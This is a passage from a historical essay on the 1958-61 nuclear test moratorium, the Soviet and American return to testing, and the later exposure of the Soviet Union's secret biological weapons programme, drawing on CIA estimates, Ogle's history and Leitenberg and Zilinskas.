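| 4,000 lb | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| 6,000 lb | 9.0 | 7.2 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 lb | 23 | none identified | 23 | 29 |
| 25,000 lb | none identified | none identified | none identified | 100 |

The later figures date from after both countries had tested. The United States had widened its lead in weapons weighing 2,000 pounds, while the Soviet Union had moved ahead in those weighing 6,000 pounds. The Soviet lead was only 15 percent, which is less than the likely error in the estimates. The clearest Soviet advantage was in very heavy bombs, partly because the United States had not built any that size. According to the briefing, the United States could design a 30,000-pound bomb of 50 to 60 megatons without another test.

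The table also gives a rough idea of what would have happened if the United States had not resumed testing. Soviet designs from late 1962 had yields about 30 percent higher than pre-1961 American designs at 2,000 and 4,000 pounds, and about 50 percent higher at 6,000 pounds. The Soviet Union would still have been far behind at 600 pounds. This comparison overstates what the Soviet Union had gained by early 1962, because it includes a second Soviet test series. But it suggests that without new American tests, the Soviet Union would have overtaken the United States in medium and heavy warheads.

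### Bigger explosions and better weapons

A much larger yield gave only a limited advantage against a well-protected target. The CIA briefing estimated that a 1.2-megaton explosion would severely damage an underground silo for the American Minuteman missile from up to 0.43 miles away, and a 100-megaton explosion from up to 1.9 miles. The larger explosion has 83 times the yield but reaches only about 4.4 times as far, because the damage radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. A missile that landed closer could do the same damage with a far smaller warhead, so the briefing concluded that greater accuracy would help more than greater yield.

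The same reasoning applies to the missiles the Soviet Union was deploying. According to an American list from December 1962, the new Soviet intercontinental missile, the SS-7, could carry 5 to 5.8 megatons with the latest warhead designs, instead of 3. The warhead could then destroy a silo from about a fifth to a quarter farther away. This was useful, but new American designs offered similar increases in yield, such as from 4.5 to 8 megatons for some Atlas missiles.

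It was also unclear whether a Soviet missile could carry the giant bomb. Khrushchev had claimed to have rockets for it, and Time's *The Atom* reported that the Soviet Union might well fit a bomb of more than 50 megatons onto a missile with the rocket power it was known to have. But almost two years later, the CIA still thought the Soviet Union probably had no missile that could carry the 100-megaton version to the United States, so an aircraft would have to drop it for the time being.

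Time's report was alarming, describing "giant strides" in Soviet strategic weapons and the grimmest meeting of Kennedy's presidency. Its main point about warhead weight was sound, since Soviet designers had improved a great deal. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which had access to the secret findings, announced on 9 December 1961 that there was no reason to believe the balance of nuclear power had shifted in the Soviet Union's favour. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the announcement in its newsletter, FAS (1962), when it asked what the United States might gain by testing.

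American officials were perhaps less worried about the Soviet bombs themselves than about what the Soviet Union might learn from testing them, especially anything useful for missile defence. An explosion high in the atmosphere can disable an incoming warhead, but it can also blind the radar tracking it, and neither country could learn enough about these effects without high-altitude tests. By 1963 the Soviet Union had conducted six tests above 100,000 feet, compared with ten by the United States. The CIA concluded that neither side could be confident that a missile defence based on such limited data would work. It also thought the Soviet Union knew no more than the United States about how very large explosions affected missile silos.

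### The second series

The Soviet Union tested again from August to December 1962, after the Americans had resumed atmospheric tests. The American counts for the two series were:

| Yield | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kilotons | 24 | 35 |
| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 6 | 11 |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 12 | 14 |
| Over 10 megatons | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 44 | 66 |

This series was also larger in total yield. By early October, with fewer than half the tests done, the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group estimated the yield so far at 130 megatons, about as much as the whole 1961 series.

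The additional explosions seem to have brought smaller military gains. In February 1963 a committee reviewed the analysis of the tests between 100 kilotons and about a megaton, and of two large bombs from the last days of the series. It found that the Soviet Union had somewhat extended its capabilities, but that the advances were "not of major significance" in military terms (NSAM 205 Committee, 1963). Neither large bomb seemed to involve a radical advance.

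Bethe's report that month, attached to *Memorandum from Gould to the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense* (Gould, 1963), described considerable technical progress in the upper part of the same range. The two judgments are compatible, because a better warhead does not necessarily let an army or air force do anything important that it could not do before. Bethe's group also noted that the United States had worked much harder on bombs of this size.

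In August the NSAM 205 Committee similarly concluded that the Soviet Union had improved its light warheads for the battlefield and for air defence, but that this had not significantly changed its military capabilities. Some doubt remained about the smallest devices, because they could have escaped detection. These reviews covered only part of the 1962 series, since the group had dealt with the other big bombs in an earlier report. They also did not directly assess the 1961 tests, which probably brought greater gains because Soviet designers had gone almost three years without a test.

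### The political cost

People around the world had greeted the 1958 halt in testing with relief, according to a US *National Intelligence Estimate* on the likely reaction to renewed American testing. The Soviet Union must have expected criticism for ending the halt. The September estimate suggested that Soviet leaders hoped that fear would outweigh the anger and that neutral governments would press Washington to negotiate over Berlin.

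The same estimate found that a conference of neutral countries in Belgrade, which opened two days after the Soviet announcement, had tended to bear out this hope. But by November, Edward Murrow, who ran the American government's overseas information agency, had told Kennedy's advisers that most nations had reacted with more anger than fear, according to *Notes on National Security Council Meeting*. The Western powers also stayed in West Berlin.

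The United States gained some of the political benefit. When it resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962, India, Egypt and Indonesia reacted with even more restraint than American officials had expected. In *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy*, the State Department attributed the mild response partly to Moscow having broken the moratorium first. The United States had also explained its reasons to other governments in advance.

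The Soviet Union also lost the weak American promise of restraint. In November 1961 Arthur Dean, the American negotiator in Geneva, said the United States would make no commitment to refrain from testing until the two sides had signed a treaty. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the resumed talks quotes Dean blaming the Soviet attempt to gain a "unilateral advantage".

Khrushchev might have avoided much of this damage by waiting. Kennedy had told Macmillan that any American tests would be underground unless the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing. American underground tests would have freed the Soviet Union from its promise and put the first blame on Washington. In August, Kennedy asked his advisers about the possibility that the Soviet Union would follow American underground tests with atmospheric ones, and Bradbury warned that it could then overtake the United States. By going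 first, Khrushchev got his results sooner, perhaps by several months, but he made it much easier for Kennedy to approve atmospheric tests too. He could not be sure, however, that the Americans would resume testing at all.

### How far the balance moved

American defence officials worried more about what might follow the Soviet series than about what it had already achieved. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that autumn that it had changed the situation militarily and politically. But at the council's meeting on 2 November, he saw no overriding reason to hurry tests of weapons the United States already had. He worried that without tests of new designs and of weapons effects, the American programme would stagnate and the Soviet Union would eventually overcome the American lead.

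The United States could take this view because it had far more ways to deliver its bombs. In *Memorandum from Smith to National Security Council*, Smith (1961) circulated a draft presidential statement for the same meeting. The draft claimed that the United States had "many times more" nuclear power and long-range bombers and missiles than any other nation, and that the American force left after a surprise attack would still be larger than the attacker's whole force had been. It is weak evidence for the exact size of the lead, because it gave no figures, was meant to reassure the public, and included parts that Kennedy's advisers objected to.

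However, the CIA's secret 1963 assessment supports the general picture. The Soviet Union had only a few SS-6s, its first intercontinental missiles, ready for use. By then it was deploying the SS-7 in considerable numbers, but most of its missile sites still had no protection against a nearby explosion, so the American force was distinctly more likely to survive an attack. Nuclear tests could improve warheads and make each Soviet missile more destructive, but they could not provide more missiles that could reach the United States, which was what the Soviet Union mainly lacked in 1961.

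## How the United States resumed nuclear testing

The United States resumed testing underground 16 days after the Soviet announcement of August 1961, but it did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the announcement. During the moratorium it had kept some ability to test underground but had largely lost the ability to test in the atmosphere. Kennedy was also much slower to approve atmospheric tests. The most detailed account of both efforts comes from Ogle, a Los Alamos scientist who helped to run them and believed strongly that the country needed to test.

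### The laboratories without tests

In August 1958 Eisenhower told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Defense Department to stay able to test, in case the Soviet Union was only playing for time. The laboratories therefore had to keep people whose main job had stopped, and they did so mostly by giving them related work. Los Alamos put its test division in charge of trials of nuclear rocket reactors in Nevada, which gave its engineers and its experts on radioactive clouds real work. Livermore worked on Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging harbours, and led the research on detecting underground tests.

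By Ogle's account, the Los Alamos group that measured the inner workings of hydrogen bombs had very poor morale by the end of the moratorium. The laboratory also nearly lost its ability to record how fast a nuclear reaction grows, one of the basic measurements in any weapons test.

Weapons design continued during the moratorium. Edward Teller, by then Livermore's director, expected that designers could produce one or two more generations of weapons without tests, at least in some areas, by relying on longer calculations and using more nuclear material than a tested design would need. But he expected progress to be much slower. According to Time, by the autumn of 1961 the laboratories had developed some 30 weapons since the moratorium began and were anxious to test them.

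Weapons officials had warned in May 1959 that some of the warheads they could offer the armed services would be less reliable and have less predictable yields than the services wanted. The laboratories had also prepared for "one-point" tests, which check that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off its ordinary explosive at a single point. General Starbird, who ran the AEC's weapons division, apparently refused to allow these tests. Ogle found a complaint about the refusal that someone at Los Alamos had written on a message in 1959.

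The organisations that carried out tests shrank much faster than the design teams:

| Organisation | Before the moratorium | During it |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore's test staff | about 350 | about 150 by early 1960 |
| Air Force Special Weapons Center | about 1,000 | 14 in 1961 |
| Army staff at the Eniwetok test site | 1,000 | 20 in December 1959 |
| Planning staff for the Pacific tests | about 60 | none after August 1959 |

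The Air Force figures probably cover only people who worked on tests. The smallest of these groups, the planning staff, may have been the most important. It asked every experimenter what he needed and turned the answers into requests for ships, aircraft and equipment. Ogle thought disbanding it was possibly the most damaging step of the moratorium.

### Preparing for the wrong tests

These cuts made sense to the people who ordered them because, by April 1959, the AEC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House all believed that any future tests would take place underground or far out in space. They expected public fear of fallout to rule out atmospheric tests even if the Geneva talks failed. The State Department also disliked using Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll that the United States held in trust for the United Nations.

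Ogle doubts that any of the officials involved thought worldwide fallout was a serious danger. The public had better reason to worry than he suggests. Burr and Montford report that in 2001 American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s might have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

Planners therefore spent much effort on tests that never took place. In May 1959 the AEC drew up a programme of space tests. It would cost about $185 million at lower altitudes, or about $320 million for a system that could test more than 100,000 kilometres from Earth. Meanwhile the Army was packing up at Eniwetok. In January 1960 the secretary of defence stopped all his department's preparations for nuclear tests.

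Preparations in Nevada went better, though not well. The site was supposed to be ready to test within 90 days of an order, but Washington would not pay for all the construction this required. The two laboratories also disagreed about where to test, with Livermore preferring tunnels and Los Alamos preferring deep vertical holes. Most of the money went into tunnels, which Ogle, who worked at Los Alamos, considered the wrong choice for developing weapons.

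By the spring of 1961 the AEC was losing hope of a treaty and very quietly resumed preparations for testing. General Betts, Starbird's successor, warned that news of the work might suggest that the United States was not negotiating in good faith. The AEC charged some of the tunnelling to its research on detecting tests. It could not find a discreet way to drill the holes Los Alamos wanted, and it put off buying the special cables that carry measurements out of a test. In mid-August Betts estimated that the site was ready for perhaps four tests that would produce useful data.

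This part of the delay came from American policy rather than from the moratorium, which covered only explosions. Since January 1960 the United States had considered itself free to resume even those. As with the warships that Congress would not pay for in the 1920s, the Americans held back more than they had promised to. They had some reason for caution, since newspapers had already reported on the Nevada tunnels in July 1961 and Kennedy still hoped for a treaty.

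### Sixteen days

On 31 August, the day after the Soviet announcement, Betts told the laboratories that they could stop hiding their preparations. He wanted an explosion by 14 September and made clear that meeting that deadline mattered more than collecting data. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied the next day that his senior staff thought this "insane". The Soviet Union had not yet exploded a device, and Bradbury feared that it was luring the United States into testing first.

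The first Soviet explosion, later on 1 September, removed this worry. Kennedy announced on 5 September that the United States would resume testing underground. In the hectic days that followed in Nevada, a blade cut one of the scarce cables, and the crews took what they needed from the nuclear rocket programme.

Los Alamos could have fired its first device on 10 or 11 September, but Kennedy chose to begin with a Livermore device because Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had asked for an early explosion that foreign observers would notice. Kennedy did not want two tests on one day, so he told Los Alamos to wait until the 16th.

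Livermore fired its device, called Antler, in a tunnel on 15 September. A few minutes later radioactive gas began to pour out of the tunnel entrance, and the laboratory lost almost all its data. The United States had answered Moscow politically in 16 days, but weapon designers learned almost nothing from the test, so that figure understates the American response time.

Underground explosions remained difficult to measure. To follow a nuclear reaction as it grows, instruments have to record gamma rays from the first faint signal to a far stronger peak. In the open air, scientists had used ten or fifteen similar detectors, each covering a different part of that range, with the nearest beside the bomb and the farthest about 1,000 to 1,500 yards away. Underground, the farthest detector was at first only about 40 feet from the bomb. The scientists had to use insensitive detectors and heavy shielding,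 and the radiation was so strong that the cables began to act as detectors. Ogle writes that it took perhaps a year to develop systems that recorded everything the designers wanted.

Underground tests were also slow and expensive. They cost $2 million to $4 million each, about twice as much as atmospheric tests by Betts's estimate, and each explosion could contaminate a tunnel that the laboratories needed again. In November 1961 Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told Kennedy that one group of tunnels might handle only a very few explosions of around 100 kilotons a year. Bradbury had doubted that anyone could test much above 100 kilotons underground. He was wrong, but in 1961 his opinion strengthened the case for resuming atmospheric tests.

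### Why atmospheric tests took until April

Kennedy was in no hurry to resume atmospheric testing. On 3 September he and Harold Macmillan offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests that would need no new inspections, and Khrushchev turned it down six days later. In October the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed atmospheric tests for November. At a meeting on the proposal, McNamara agreed with critics that the Chiefs' paper was poor, and the participants recommended only that the United States reserve its freedom to test. Kennedy ordered preparations for atmospheric tests on 2 November, 64 days after the Soviet announcement.

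He also required that each test provide information of substantial military importance that the country could not reasonably get another way, and that the need for it outweigh the harm from fallout. The tests were to be ready in four months and last no more than three.

The military and the AEC then had to rebuild what they had given up. They created a new task force in late October, about four months after abolishing what remained of the old one. It planned to have 69 people within a month and 228 within four. Some of the aircraft it needed to collect radioactive samples were already being used to monitor the Soviet tests.

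The United States also had nowhere to test. Secretary of State Dean Rusk opposed a return to Eniwetok, so the government looked to Christmas Island, a British-controlled atoll south of Hawaii. Time reported early in 1962 that Britain had agreed to let the Americans use it.

The task force could have dropped bombs over the open sea, but it would have learned much less from them. Scientists calculated the yield of a large explosion by filming how fast its fireball grew, and to work out the fireball's diameter from the film they had to know how far away the camera was. Because the yield depends on the fifth power of the diameter, an error of 5 percent in that distance changes the calculated yield by about a quarter. Instruments on ships and aircraft could not yet measure the distance accurately enough, which was an important reason for wanting an island with fixed radar.

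The laboratories and the Air Force did try to arrange tests sooner. Under a plan called Everready, bombers would drop a few weapons near Hawaii or Johnston Island, a small island in the Pacific. In October Betts asked the laboratories to be ready by 1 December. Later in October a bomber released a dummy weapon to test the system, and its fuse went off 3,000 feet below the aircraft instead of 3,000 feet above the ground. Everready never went ahead, although the task force later used much of its equipment.

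The loss of Eniwetok and its staff may not explain the whole delay. Ogle thought the United States would have used the atoll if it had maintained it, but he was not sure that the tests would have started any sooner or produced more information. The timetable supports his doubts. Kennedy's advisers recommended being ready by 1 April 1962 largely because the missiles for the high-altitude tests would not be available until about June, and Kennedy wanted the whole series over within three months. In September 1961, planners had thought they could stage a few crude tests at Eniwetok within two or three months, so a president in more of a hurry could probably have had an atmospheric explosion around the end of the year, though not a very informative one.

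### Operation Dominic

In the Pacific series, Operation Dominic, the United States set off more than 30 nuclear explosions. The laboratories wanted to test new high-yield designs, the armed services wanted to try out complete weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to know what nuclear explosions did high above the Earth.

The largest group was 24 bombs dropped from aircraft near Christmas Island, 12 from each laboratory. The laboratories had wanted more. In November Livermore had proposed 26 tests and Los Alamos 15. The AEC's staff cut the combined list to 24, including two at high altitude. Kennedy asked Seaborg to shorten it further but later allowed some additions. Teller warned Kennedy that the series would fall well short of its main objectives because nobody had planned for it, and that its chief value might be to make a better one possible in 1963.

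Most of the devices worked well, and the drops caused little damage on the island. The tests also seem to have restored much of the American progress in warheads. The United States widened its lead in 2,000-pound warheads, according to the CIA's figures.

The Navy tested two complete weapons, the Polaris missile and the ASROC anti-submarine rocket. Such tests can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss, but these two were not fully realistic. According to the four colleagues who completed Ogle's history after his death, the testers had to modify the weapons because no nuclear weapon in its normal military form was safe enough for a full-scale test in peacetime.

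The high-altitude tests went much worse. The Pentagon wanted to learn how explosions there affected radar, communications and incoming warheads, all of which mattered for missile defence. The task force launched most of these bombs from Johnston Island on Thor missiles. After earlier failures, a test called Starfish Prime succeeded on 8 July. Observers on Kwajalein, 1,400 miles away, saw a white flash and then a red glow that covered much of the eastern sky for several minutes.

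On 25 July another Thor caught fire on its launch pad. The safety officer blew up the missile and its warhead to prevent a larger explosion, which contaminated the pad with plutonium. The task force spent weeks cleaning the pad and built a second one. The test, called Bluegill, succeeded only on the fourth attempt, on 26 October. The last high-altitude test took place on 3 November. Kennedy had wanted to finish the series in three months, but it lasted more than six.

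Starfish Prime also affected satellites in ways the planners had not fully expected. On 5 September Kennedy cancelled a test planned for much farther out in space, partly to avoid more such effects and partly because he did not want to develop another way of testing. Instruments carried alongside Starfish Prime should have shown what X-rays do to materials at close range, but some tumbled or ended up in the wrong place. So the Americans got only some of the information they wanted about missile defence.

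### Faults in untested warheads

Ogle's editors reject the idea that the good results at Christmas Island show the laboratories could manage without tests. They write that underground tests later in the 1960s uncovered serious problems in warheads already in service, and that without those tests a large part of the American stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the middle of the decade.

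Their main witness is Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, who told a congressional panel in September 1985 that during the moratorium the laboratory had certified some weapons without testing them because it trusted its theory and computer programs too much. Some worked when the laboratory finally tested them, and others did not. He also described a much newer strategic warhead that the laboratory had certified and begun to produce. Most of its experts saw no need for another test, but a few insisted on one under conditions they had not tried before, and the warhead failed.

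Thorn was in a position to know, and such mistakes are awkward for a laboratory to admit. But he was also arguing against a test ban. In the passages the editors quote, he names no weapon and gives no count, so it is hard to tell how many warheads would have failed in a war. His more recent example shows that designers could be badly wrong after two decades of regular testing, so the moratorium cannot explain every such fault.

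Hidden faults matter less to the balance between two countries if both have stopped testing. Soviet designers presumably made mistakes between 1958 and 1961 too, but the United States risked letting the Soviet Union find and correct its own mistakes first. The Soviet Union resumed testing about two weeks before the United States resumed underground tests and almost eight months before it resumed atmospheric tests. The American problems that Thorn described came to light only later.

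### Whether keeping the pledge cost the United States

Kennedy agreed with those who thought it had. In his address of 2 March 1962 he said that a country refraining from tests "obviously cannot match the gains of a nation conducting tests", and that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He had considered keeping the laboratories permanently ready to test but found this "impossible of execution", because leading scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place.

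During the Soviet test series, Time wrote that the moratorium had "penalized" the United States and that its lead had shrunk badly, though it still had more and better weapons. According to Burr and Montford, the Joint Chiefs argued in April 1963 that the country could stay ahead in every area of nuclear weapons only by testing energetically in all environments, including the atmosphere. McNamara disagreed, telling other officials that the United States faced more risk without a test ban treaty because other countries would be free to test.

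Urgency varied even within the laboratories. On 8 September 1961, a week into the Soviet series, Bradbury advised against rushing back into atmospheric testing. He wanted to see first what his laboratory could do underground. Ogle also writes that most of the experienced testers had stayed through the moratorium, enough for the laboratories to respond quickly and even improve their methods.

The critics were right that the United States lost time, money and data when it had to rebuild its Pacific testing organisation. They were also right that it could not have ignored the Soviet tests for long, since Soviet warheads would probably have overtaken American ones in the medium and heavy classes. But the damage was mostly to its ability to test. The American lead in bombers and missiles in 1961 was too large for an eight-month delay in testing warheads to erase.

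This argument returned when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1963 to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* quotes Kennedy telling the public that a limited ban was "safer by far" than an unlimited arms race. Teller opposed the treaty. The Joint Chiefs could have defeated it in the Senate by opposing it, but at the hearings they accepted it on conditions. The treaty also let the laboratories continue testing underground, which avoided the main problem the moratorium had caused them.

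### The four safeguards

The Joint Chiefs' conditions became four promises, known as safeguards. The editors of Ogle's history describe what had become of them by 1985:

| What the government promised | Position in 1985 |
|---|---|
| A vigorous underground test programme | more or less intact |
| Strong weapons laboratories | more or less intact |
| Readiness to resume banned tests promptly | lapsed in 1975 |
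| The ability to monitor other countries' tests | reviving after years of neglect |

The promise of readiness came directly from the experience of 1961, and it committed the government to much of what Kennedy had called impossible 17 months earlier. At first the government took the promise seriously. The Air Force provided several large jets as flying laboratories, along with modified B-52 bombers and a fleet of aircraft to collect samples. A unit at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico kept them ready, and laboratory staff who had worked on Dominic joined it for realistic exercises. These aircraft could make measurements that had required an island in 1962.

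The effort lasted about 12 years. As atmospheric tests seemed less likely, other programmes competed for the money, and even senators who had supported the safeguard turned to more pressing matters. In 1975 the Air Force withdrew its support, and President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the promise. By 1985 much of the equipment was obsolete, other agencies controlled many of the sites, and hardly anyone with the necessary experience was left. The treaty has no end date and is still in force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

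Readiness was therefore possible, despite what Kennedy had said, though he was right that it would be hard to keep up for a test that might never happen. The two promises that lasted best were the ones that gave people regular work. The editors draw a similar lesson from 1961, when the United States could resume testing in Nevada within weeks, mainly because work on rocket reactors and Plowshare had kept experienced people employed.

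The same concern came up in 1978, when President Carter was seeking a ban on all nuclear tests. After a long argument within the government, he decided that any ban should last only a few years and allow experiments with very small nuclear yields. Supporters of the experiments believed they would help the laboratories maintain existing warheads and stay ready to resume full-scale underground tests when the ban expired.

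## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union hid its breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, though it had announced its return to nuclear testing in advance. Most of what outsiders know about the weapons programme comes from scientists in its supposedly civilian half. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed many of them for a history published in 2012. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) notes that the officers who ran the programme have only ever denied it or called it defensive. Historians therefore know a good deal about the laboratories but much less about what the generals wanted the weapons for.

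### The decision of 1971

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s some officials in its Defence Ministry thought that the work was achieving little and that a country with so many nuclear weapons did not need it. President Nixon had reached a similar view of the American programme, which he ended in November 1969. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to a treaty banning biological weapons. At the end of that year the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme.

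Zilinskas traces much of this decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's top leadership. Soviet biology was well behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up in genetic engineering. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the new techniques were vital to national defence. Former colleagues remembered him complaining that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure that Ovchinnikov said this. Several of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov was interested in weapons mainly as a way to gain influence and money.

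He also needed an ally in the armed forces, because Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to the generals. He found one in Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the biological programme since 1954 and wanted to save it from its critics. The General Staff, which planned the country's forces, had its own reasons to listen. It believed the United States was ahead in nuclear missiles and worried about a border war with China. One of its senior planners later said the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the west.

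The planners also had good reason to think they would not be caught, because the convention would have no inspectors. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret among six factors behind the decision. This cannot have been the main factor, since being able to hide a weapon is not a reason to want one, but inspections would have made the plan much riskier.

### Biopreparat

A top-secret order of 1971 created Biopreparat, which looked like part of the Soviet drug and microbiology industry but reported to the 15th Directorate, Smirnov's new department in the Defence Ministry. The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry making medicines and food supplements from microbes, so new biological institutes and factories did not look out of place. Soviet officials called this kind of cover story a "legend". In 1974 a second order promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming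 and industry, which gave civilian institutes real work in the same science.

Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the programme. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the others. By Leitenberg's count they had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities between them, as well as a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. One branch worked on weapons against people and another on weapons against livestock and crops. Estimates of the total workforce go up to about 65,000, though this probably includes many people in support or ordinary civilian jobs.

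The programme relied less on stockpiles than its size might suggest. At least seven or eight of its factories existed mainly to start production if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. They could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. This also suited a secret programme, because a factory with no weapons in it is easier to pass off as civilian.

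Even within the Soviet government, very few people knew about the programme. It had its own security clearance and was more secret than the nuclear weapons programme, which broke no treaty. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners about Soviet strategy since 1965. Zilinskas cites the resulting two volumes as an example of how well the secrecy worked, because they do not contain the word "biological".

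Nobody has established what the programme cost. Several ministries funded it, and Soviet prices are a poor guide to what the country gave up. The workforce gives a rough idea of the scale. If it averaged 30,000 people between 1975 and 1992, the programme used about half a million person-years of work while it was in breach of the convention.

### What Moscow believed about the Americans

Soviet weapons scientists had to attend briefings where the KGB, the security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found this crude, but others may well have believed it, since the Soviet press and military journals carried much the same claims.

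The American government had helped to spread this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon ended the offensive programme, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret. Leitenberg writes that other parts of the government did not know about these messages. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of them in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year.

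Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat who wrote about Soviet policy, suggested in 2000 that the deception might have led to the Soviet expansion, which the Central Committee approved a few months later. Leitenberg looked into this and concluded that the deception did not drive the decision. He had interviewed Soviet officials and senior scientists from the programme, and had obtained Central Committee papers that contain no reference to the American messages. The papers are weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. The interviews are stronger evidence, though few of the people who made the decision were still alive to take part.

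Zilinskas pays more attention to Soviet distrust. He thinks Smirnov probably told sceptical generals that Washington had moved its programme into companies and universities, and that Soviet military intelligence, which often exaggerated American capabilities, would have supported him. American publications made the story easier to believe. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article speculating about weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have had official approval, and Soviet officers may have assumed this one did too.

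These accounts are consistent if false reports about America were useful to people who already wanted the programme. The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that the American programme had ended, and in two decades their services never found a site where it could have continued. Direct access to American sites didn't change much either. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons buildings that were being turned into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Kanatjan Alibekov, then the second most senior official in Biopreparat, toured American sites with another Soviet group in December 1991. He later wrote that the trip convinced him the American programme was over, and he defected within a year of it.

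### From suspicion to proof

Starting in April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because the disease occurs naturally in the region's livestock. But the city had a military biological laboratory, and Western intelligence suspected an accident there. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the first conference to review the convention. Soviet officials again blamed meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to defend that explanation.

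Many Western scientists thought the Soviet explanation might be true. Even an accident at the laboratory would not have proved that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, because defensive research can also involve anthrax. The United States could have complained to the United Nations Security Council, as the convention allows, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

In January 1984 the American government formally accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme and of being involved in producing, transferring and using toxins (quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*). The toxin charge rested partly on reports of a poisonous "yellow rain" in Laos and Cambodia, but several scientists argued that the samples were bee droppings. The accusation about the programme was correct, but the yellow rain dispute gave critics a reason to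 doubt the evidence for it.

Western governments' doubts ended in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. (Zilinskas dates this to March, but October is the usual date and the one Leitenberg gives.) Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and could describe the organisation from the inside. In March 1990 the American and British governments asked Moscow to close the programme. They raised it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but kept the dispute private, probably because they wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's help with German reunification and nuclear arms cuts.

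Gorbachev denied everything, but Leitenberg is certain from Politburo papers that he knew about the programme. Soviet leaders had begun discussing it in November 1986, under the heading "Special Problems", and had considered destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. They apparently did not start destroying the stockpiles until late 1989. Gorbachev's generals also lied to him habitually, and by 1991 he was too weak politically to confront them easily.

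After the Soviet Union dissolved, the United States pressed Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, to publicly admit that the programme had existed and had continued until March 1992. He also admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which he was well placed to know because he had been the region's party chief at the time. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had once found the Soviet explanation plausible, then visited the city and showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

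Yeltsin promised to shut the programme down and dismiss its leaders, but he did neither. Alibekov, now calling himself Ken Alibek, reached the United States later in 1992. That September Russia had signed a statement with the United States and Britain promising access to its military biological sites. Russian negotiators then stalled over how to arrange the visits, and the talks ended in 1996. Western teams had seen Biopreparat institutes, but Russia never let them into the Defence Ministry's three main laboratories.

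| Event | Date | Years after the convention took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk | April 1979 | 4 |
| The United States asks for an explanation | March 1980 | 5 |
| First formal American finding of a breach | January 1984 | almost 9 |
| Pasechnik defects | October 1989 | 14½ |
| Yeltsin admits the programme | early 1992 | 17 |
| Talks on visiting the military sites end | 1996 | 21 |

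About ten years passed between suspicion and proof of the Soviet programme. The proof came from a senior insider who defected, after satellites, spies and the convention's own procedures had failed to provide it.

### What was ready to use

Alibek gave the most alarming account of the programme in his 1999 book *Biohazard*, which described stocks of hundreds of tons of anthrax, large quantities of smallpox and plague, and plans to put biological warheads on missiles aimed at American cities. If he was right, the Soviet Union had a second way to destroy the population of the United States, and the Americans had almost no defence against it.

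Leitenberg and Zilinskas found more limited results. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents together with the means to deliver them, but its stockpiles still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified. The programme had set out to apply the new biology to weapons, but after almost twenty years that work had apparently not changed the stockpiles.

The two accounts differ most on how the weapons could be delivered. Leitenberg writes that the Soviet military had built them for aircraft that could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. That leaves Europe and China as the places where these weapons could have been used.

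Alibek had a much better view of the programme than any outsider, and he was right about its existence and general size. He was less well placed to know about missiles and targets, because these belonged to the armed forces, and Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions. Alibek may have heard about a plan or an early project and mistaken it for a weapon in service. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's estimate is the better one on present evidence, but they could not see the military archives either, so their failure to find a warhead does not completely rule one out.

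The Soviet lead over the United States also consisted partly of repeated American work. According to Leitenberg, nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 had visibly begun in the American programme before 1969, and Soviet designers apparently copied technical details that the Pentagon had carelessly published. The United States had once stockpiled biological weapons and could probably have rebuilt some of them within a few years, but it never tried to, even after 1989.

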